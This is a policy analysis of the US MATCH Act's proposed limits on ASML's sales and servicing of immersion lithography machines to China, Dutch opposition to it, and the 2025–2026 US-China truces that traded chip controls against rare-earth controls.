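The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Its current dispute with Washington is over the older immersion machines, which Chinese foundries own in large numbers and use to make AI chips. The MATCH Act, an American bill that would end sales of these machines to China, is the clearest test of how far the allies will go in restricting exports. By December 2026 the Dutch government was openly lobbying Congress against it.

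### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States cannot cut China off from chipmaking tools by restricting American companies alone. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. If the controls applied only to American companies, Chinese customers could often buy from Japan instead.

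American officials claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. US regulations apply to foreign-made items in two main ways. Under the de minimis rule, an item needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is normally 25% for exports to China, but officials can lower it to zero. The foreign direct product rule depends on the technology used to make the item, so it can apply even if the item has no American parts.

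The MATCH Act would use both routes and set the threshold for American content at zero. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) also covers foreign machines containing chips that officials presume were made with American software or equipment. Nearly all chips fit that description, so the bill would cover almost every modern machine. Officials could also restrict what ASML may do with the American components in a machine without controlling the machine itself.

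### From the EUV ban to licences for older machines

After the Dutch government blocked the EUV sale in 2019, Chinese manufacturers switched to DUV machines. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese plants and began pressing the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Japan introduced licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands required them for ASML's newer immersion machines that September. In October 2023 the United States extended its own licensing to two older ASML models going to advanced Chinese plants by setting the de minimis threshold for American content in them at zero. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models.

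Dutch officials gained control over more machines and kept the right to decide each case. They approved exports fairly generously, since most of the immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024 went to China. In December 2024 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act would make such exemptions depend on whether a country's controls match American policy in practice.

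### What each version of the MATCH Act would do

Later the same month, Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House bill, offered a softer version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | House bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
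| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Tools covered | All immersion DUV machines and several other tools, by name | Tools on specified American control lists |
| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed Chinese plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with no stated policy of denial |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

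If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports. It could lift these controls once the ally adopted equivalent rules, and would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those rules. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 under the first version and 28 August 2027 under the second, before any extension.

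Both versions define servicing broadly, to include remote software updates, training and advice as well as repairs. The substitute is slightly ambiguous about how servicing should be treated, because a reporting clause says officials should review service licences under "the same standard", which might mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

The bill would also restrict more than ASML's sales. The original version names the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, which CXMT needs for its high-bandwidth memory. Both versions would stop allied companies from supplying Chinese toolmakers, whose immersion machines still depend on German lenses and Japanese parts. The bill would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK hynix, which gives South Korea less reason to oppose it.

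The sponsors' Senate bill also included a policy of denying service licences, and supporters then attached the measure to the annual defence policy bill. The House passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version over the war with Iran and the growth in spending, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The two chambers normally negotiate a common text before they vote again, so the servicing ban could still be changed or dropped.

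Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said in December that the MATCH Act was too broad and needed amending. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the act may be delayed until 2027 if Congress cannot amend it before finishing the defence bill. Gallego still expects enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, so a delay would not necessarily end the effort.

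### The case for the bill and the Dutch objection

The bill's supporters argue that China is building up its industry with the tools it can still buy. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones. Controls on particular plants cannot easily prevent this, so the bill covers the whole country. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, says Beijing will also use the machines to build its own toolmakers and eventually push ASML out of the market.

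American companies also have a commercial interest in equal treatment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* names fairness as one motive for the bill, and the House substitute forbids extensions that would harm American firms' technological lead over allied competitors. Dutch politicians therefore have some reason to suspect that the bill has purposes besides security.

The Dutch government says that export licensing is its own decision. It told Politico that the reach of the US bill to curb ASML's exports was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It prefers to judge applications one at a time and fears that a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking. Dutch critics point to Nvidia, which Washington allowed to sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. An American official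 could answer that a lithography machine is more dangerous to sell because it makes chips for many years. The Dutch parliament is unlikely to be satisfied with that answer if it is asked to give up ASML's sales while Nvidia can still sell some chips to China.

China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Its share was higher in 2025, at 33% of €32.7 billion according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), or about 30% according to Manufacturing Dive, which cites the company's annual report. Service work in China is usually estimated at $1–1.5 billion a year, only 3–4% of ASML's 2025 sales. But Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. His estimate presumably includes lost sales of new machines that customers would not buy without service. The highest estimate puts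 $9 billion of sales to China at risk.

Dutch opposition to the US MATCH Act's chip restrictions hardened toward the end of the year. Speaking beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called them "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing to Congress, and the cabinet decided to send its own letter (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to settle such controls by consultation.

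ASML would probably comply with an American law even if the Dutch government objected, because it needs Cymer's light sources and its American customers. Washington could then get its ban without Dutch consent, but acting alone would give ASML a reason to move work out of the United States. It would also make Dutch officials less willing to help enforce the rules, for instance by watching for parts that reach China through intermediaries.

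### What would happen to machines that ASML stopped servicing

The Chinese chipmakers CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have prepared for a ban on sales by stockpiling enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Most of the harm in the first few years would therefore come from the servicing ban. Engineers disagree about whether that ban would help or hurt the United States in the long run.

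In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, estimates that China runs about 350 immersion machines worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, Chinese engineers would be free to service them, take them apart and read the data they generate, which even the plants running them cannot see. ASML uses such data to improve its next models, and the engineer thinks it is what Shanghai Aishengna, the Chinese company now building immersion machines, most lacks.

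The engineer would rather ASML kept selling China some machines, because chipmakers seldom risk a new supplier while they can buy from ASML. The engineer says that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, but that Nikon still cannot get them into advanced plants. Beijing's rule that chipmakers buy half their new equipment at home weakens this argument, because it pushes them towards Chinese suppliers even if ASML keeps selling.

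Others expect the machines to fail before China can learn much from them. ChinaTalk explains that engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full time in customers' plants, calibrating tools and replacing parts. It cites experts who think all the advanced tools could be inoperable within a year. IO+ gives a milder forecast that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. Neither forecast comes with published failure rates, so it is hard to say how quickly output would fall.

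American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC in October 2022, but the company kept producing and later expanded. This is only a partial precedent, because ASML could still use its non-American staff in China and so YMTC never had to run its lithography machines without help.

China also has machines to spare. Even at half their rated speed, roughly 70 of the 350 could cover SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026, though many of the 350 belong to memory makers or may not align layers accurately enough. Chinese engineers could strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but this would not help much if the same part wore out in all of them or if they needed software only ASML can provide.

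The fear that China would copy the hardware seems overstated. Chinese engineers already take apart older ASML machines, and they cannot tell from a dismantled lens how Zeiss polished it. The argument about data is stronger, because Low and colleagues found that making a machine reliable in a factory takes longer than getting it to work, and records from hundreds of machines would help with that. Aishengna would still have to extract the records, interpret them and find suppliers able to make better parts.

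A servicing ban could therefore reduce China's chip output for several years but help its toolmakers later. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the AI race might accept that trade-off. @lithos_graphein rejects it, believing that China's current machines will become obsolete anyway and that the passage of time helps the United States. Under the House substitute, officials could compromise by licensing maintenance at some plants and refusing it at those making AI chips. ASML's engineers would then stay at the licensed plants, where they could keep control of the machines' data and notice if equipment was moved.

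### Chinese pressure and American coalitions

China has several ways to retaliate against countries that cooperate with Washington. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its export licence rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it further tightened its controls on chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. China's 2026 export controls on Japan, which followed a dispute over Taiwan, have made such threats more credible.

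The Netherlands also had a warning of Chinese retaliation in 2025, when its government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The chips were cheap and simple, but carmakers in several countries soon ran short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order that November, after China began allowing shipments again.

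ASML now faces legal pressure from both China and the United States. Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML stopped servicing machines to comply with the MATCH Act, it could break Chinese law, and if it continued, it would break American law. It could limit its exposure by moving staff and assets out of China, but it would have to give up more of its business there.

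The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on dual-use technology among 42 countries, offers little help because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States has instead built smaller groups. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea signed the founding declaration, while the Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing. The declaration is a political commitment and does not oblige members to refuse any export licence.

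The separate American proposal for a minimum price on critical minerals could do more to hold the allies together if it led to new suppliers. A Japanese or Dutch government with another source of dysprosium or yttrium would have less to fear from Beijing when it refused to sell China chipmaking equipment. But those sources will take years to develop, and the MATCH Act would give the allies 150 or 240 days.

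## What the negotiations of 2025 and 2026 show

Since April 2025 the United States and China have repeatedly announced new trade restrictions and then suspended some of them in talks. China won American concessions through its mineral controls, most clearly in October 2025, but in most of these Washington only withdrew restrictions it had recently added. The ban on selling EUV machines to China never changed. Washington's largest relaxation of its chip controls, which covered Nvidia's H200, came without any announced Chinese concession on minerals.

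### From the first tariffs to the London deal

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on most countries. China responded two days later with its own tariffs and the licensing rule for seven rare earths. By mid-April the American tariff on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and China's tariff on American goods 125%, enough to stop much of the trade. The United States also began to require export licences for Nvidia's H20, a weak AI chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier controls.

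At talks in Geneva in May, the United States cut its tariffs to 30% and China cut its to 10% for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. Rare earths still arrived slowly, and the United States accused China of breaking the deal and restricted sales of chip-design software to it. The two governments settled the dispute in London in June. China approved more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. In August they extended the tariff truce to November.

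The administration also said in July that it would allow H20 sales again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of the agreement over magnets, a rare case of an American official openly tying an AI chip to rare earths. But he also argued that month that selling China a chip well below Nvidia's best would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

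### The subsidiaries rule and China's reply

The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Until September 2025, a listed company could often avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 29 September, the Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together owned at least 50%. For example, the rule covered a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

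China announced its six notices on rare earths, batteries and other goods on 9 October. CSIS describes them as an attempt to assert leverage before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, whereas a Chinese ministry spokesman presented them partly as a response to the subsidiaries rule. Both explanations can be true. Six detailed notices would have been hard to write in the ten days after the American rule, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and used the rule as the occasion to announce them. On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, both from 1 November.

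Neither threat took effect. Negotiators agreed terms in Kuala Lumpur, and the two leaders confirmed them in South Korea on 30 October. Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. China suspended the October notices for a year and promised to buy soybeans. Trump said that "all of the rare earth has been settled".

However, the licensing rule of April 2025 stayed in force, and the United States did not do especially well under it. According to CSIS, China's magnet exports rose by 13% in November 2025, and shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, while American imports fell by 11%.

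### Three summits in 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Supreme Court had struck down many of his tariffs. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* reports that the two sides appeared to have agreed on how Washington would restore those on China. An analysis for Congress, cited in NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), put the average American tariff on Chinese goods at about 39% at the time of the Kuala Lumpur talks. Beijing asked Washington to keep tariffs within the level agreed in Kuala Lumpur and to lower them through further talks.

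The published results mostly concerned ordinary trade. China promised to buy Boeing aircraft and, according to Fortune (2026), at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. The governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed extending the truce, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026).

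They extended it when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the extension alongside a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction, a shared position on Iran's nuclear programme and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. In *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026) saw more personal diplomacy than economic progress.

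On 9 November China said it would extend the suspension of its October 2025 controls by only two months, until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that this was part of a wider suspension of Chinese tariffs and countermeasures while the two governments negotiated a lasting deal.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States also wanted easier access to rare earths and the release of two detained Americans. China's account of the meeting did not mention any of these subjects, chip controls or the truce. It reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase from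 the May summit, but gave no details or date.

AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) compares China's promises with what it had delivered by late November. China was on course to buy the promised soybeans but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. That presumably means shipments to the United States, since China's total rare earth exports reached a record that year. As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami later that month, where analysts expected them to agree to extend the truce again.

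### Which AI chips Washington allowed

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office responsible for export controls, put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them.

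The new policy covers chips that fall below limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The figures below are calculated from the makers' published specifications.

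| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Policy for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Limit in the rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limits sit just above AMD's chip, so officials seem to have chosen the products first and the numbers afterwards.

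The rule also requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. An American laboratory has to test the chips, and the number of units of a product sold to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States. The relaxed policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company seeking H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

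Some companies doubted that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence, because the Trump administration had stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, two weeks after the Beijing summit, BIS (2026) confirmed that the subsidiaries did need one, because the requirement was older than that rule. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Beijing criticised the guidance, but that lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction.

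### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could still rent American chips that someone else owned. BIS moved to restrict this on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide licence applications case by case. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

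According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a volume is significant if its combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Running at half speed, 760 H200s would need more than eight years to do 10^26 operations, less computation than the largest training runs of 2025 used. The rule combines the TPP of data centres that are linked to work as one, so a Chinese developer cannot legally assemble a large training cluster from many small ones. Smaller amounts of computing power rented at separate sites could still be useful for answering users.

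Data centres that already served Chinese clients above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this requirement.

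The control's timing had a domestic cause, although BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls". Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive (he returned on 23 November) after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

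The rule also caused friction within the administration. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024.

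### What the two governments agreed about AI

At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that such working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

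Reports from Shenzhen in November mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that sets no limit anyone could check. Trump said only that he and Xi had talked about AI, along with trade and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

Neither Xinhua nor CBS News connects the AI agreements with chips or minerals. In Xinhua's list the truce and the AI Dialogue are separate items, and nothing suggests that either government offered one in return for the other. The agreements also include no chip counts or inspections, unlike the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

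BIS justifies the data-centre rule partly by the danger that advanced AI could help in developing weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks, risks that an AI dialogue might also be expected to cover. Washington is talking to Beijing about the dangers of advanced AI while trying to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power to build it, and Beijing has so far accepted both.

### Did China's minerals force American concessions?

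CSIS says that China's rare earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" the American use of tariffs, blacklists and export controls by forcing Washington to negotiate. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group goes further, telling Reuters that China has won an easing of the technology embargo and a more favourable American position on Taiwan, while the United States has gained nothing strategically.

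The Geneva truce of May 2025 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Carmakers were running short of magnets, which put pressure on Washington, but tariffs above 100% were also hurting American importers. Trump had already paused most of the new tariffs on other countries in April, although those countries had no rare earths to withhold.

The events of the following months are more convincing evidence. Washington lifted its design-software restrictions after China agreed to release more rare earths, and it suspended the subsidiaries rule in a deal in which China suspended its October notices. Export controls of this kind had rarely been negotiable before. Trump's remark about Lutnick, if accurate, also suggests that fear of upsetting the truce delayed enforcement against a suspected smuggler.

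But a government can add a restriction and then trade it away without ending up worse off than before. The table shows which controls each side still had in early December 2026.

| Control | Began | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States and allies** | | |
| No EUV machines for China | 2019 | In force |
| Chipmaking tools for advanced Chinese plants | October 2022 | In force, and stricter than at first |
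| AI chips of the H200's class | October 2022 | Relaxed in January 2026 |
| Licences for the H20 | April 2025 | Sales allowed again since July 2025 |
| Design software | May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 |
| Subsidiaries rule | September 2025 | Suspended |
| Overseas data centres serving Chinese firms | November 2026 | In force |
| **China** | | |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended |
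| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Six notices on rare earths and other goods | October 2025 | Suspended |

Three of the four controls that Washington lifted, relaxed or suspended dated from 2025. The restrictions on chipmaking tools, which do most to hold back China's chip industry, stayed in place through every round of talks. China's leverage over minerals therefore brought it relief from new pressure, and perhaps helped it avoid some further controls, but did not remove the older barriers.

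Washington relaxed only one older control, on chips like the H200, and pressure over minerals explains that decision poorly. It came more than a month after the truce, and neither government announced a mineral concession in return. Beijing then withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would be odd if it had pushed for access to them. Chinese negotiators may have wanted better relations more than the chips, or valued the H200 less once domestic chips improved, but neither possibility shows that minerals led Washington to relax the control.

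China also kept a working licensing system for heavy rare earths, which it did not have before April 2025 and which Washington has failed to negotiate away in at least five meetings. American concessions have not secured a normal supply. China shipped no yttrium oxide to the United States in May 2026, the month of the Beijing summit, or in June.

### Did Washington have other reasons to trade?

Trump also wanted things that had little to do with minerals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the Beijing summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that a farm deal would be easier to reach than a chip deal and could help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' midterm losses. Trump also sought Chinese support over Iran and the Strait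 of Hormuz.

These aims help explain why Trump kept meeting Xi despite getting few rare earths. They also fit the H200 decision, which gave the US government a share of the revenue and Nvidia access to a large market. BIS's text cites the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" to justify the decision and does not mention minerals. An official justification may leave out an embarrassing motive, but Beijing's cool response also suggests that minerals were not the motive.

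Domestic politics could also push Washington to tighten its controls. The rule on overseas data centres followed a scandal at Nvidia and years of pressure from Congress, where the House had already passed a bill on remote access. Washington tightened its rules on the day of a summit, seven weeks before China's wider controls could return. It would hardly have done so if Chinese minerals had given Beijing a general veto over American chip policy, as Levin argues the truce did.

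The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for the same period that China suspended its October notices, and a direct exchange is by far the most likely explanation. American officials had defended the rule as necessary for national security, and suspending it brought no revenue and pleased no important group of voters. The soybean purchases may have made the exchange easier to present at home.

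### Were both sides buying time?

Neither government appears to regard the dispute as settled. Both suspended their newest controls, first for a year and then for two months, but did not repeal them. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Reuters that Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing had learned to carry out its promises step by step, which leaves it something to hold back if Washington becomes tougher.

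This describes Beijing's conduct rather well. China kept heavy rare earths scarce, so American companies could not use the truce to build large stocks, and it kept foreign chips out while its own chipmakers expanded. Delay also suits a government that thinks its competitors in Washington will be distracted by elections and scandals.

Washington has been less consistent. Its investments in mines and separation plants make sense if it expects another cut-off, and so does restraint in the meantime. But it had little reason to approve nearly 900,000 AI chips for sale to China in six months if its main aim was to preserve its lead while reducing its dependence on minerals. The data-centre rule protects that lead but puts the truce at risk.

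The truce is also short compared with the work that each side has to do. It runs for a little over fourteen months, from the meeting in South Korea to 10 January 2027. A commercial Chinese EUV machine and a full replacement for Chinese heavy rare earths are both likely to take until the 2030s, so either government would need many more extensions. In that time the United States could at best have built a stockpile, and low shipments made even that difficult.

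The next few weeks will be a better test than the summits were. Beijing has threatened to retaliate against restrictions like the data-centre rule, and its October controls will return on 10 January unless it extends the suspension. American officials could soften the rule without repealing it by granting licences generously before the February deadline. If they did so in return for an extension, China's leverage over minerals would have weakened a chip control that Washington had adopted for its own reasons. If Beijing extends the suspension while the rule stays strict, that would suggest China needs the truce too.
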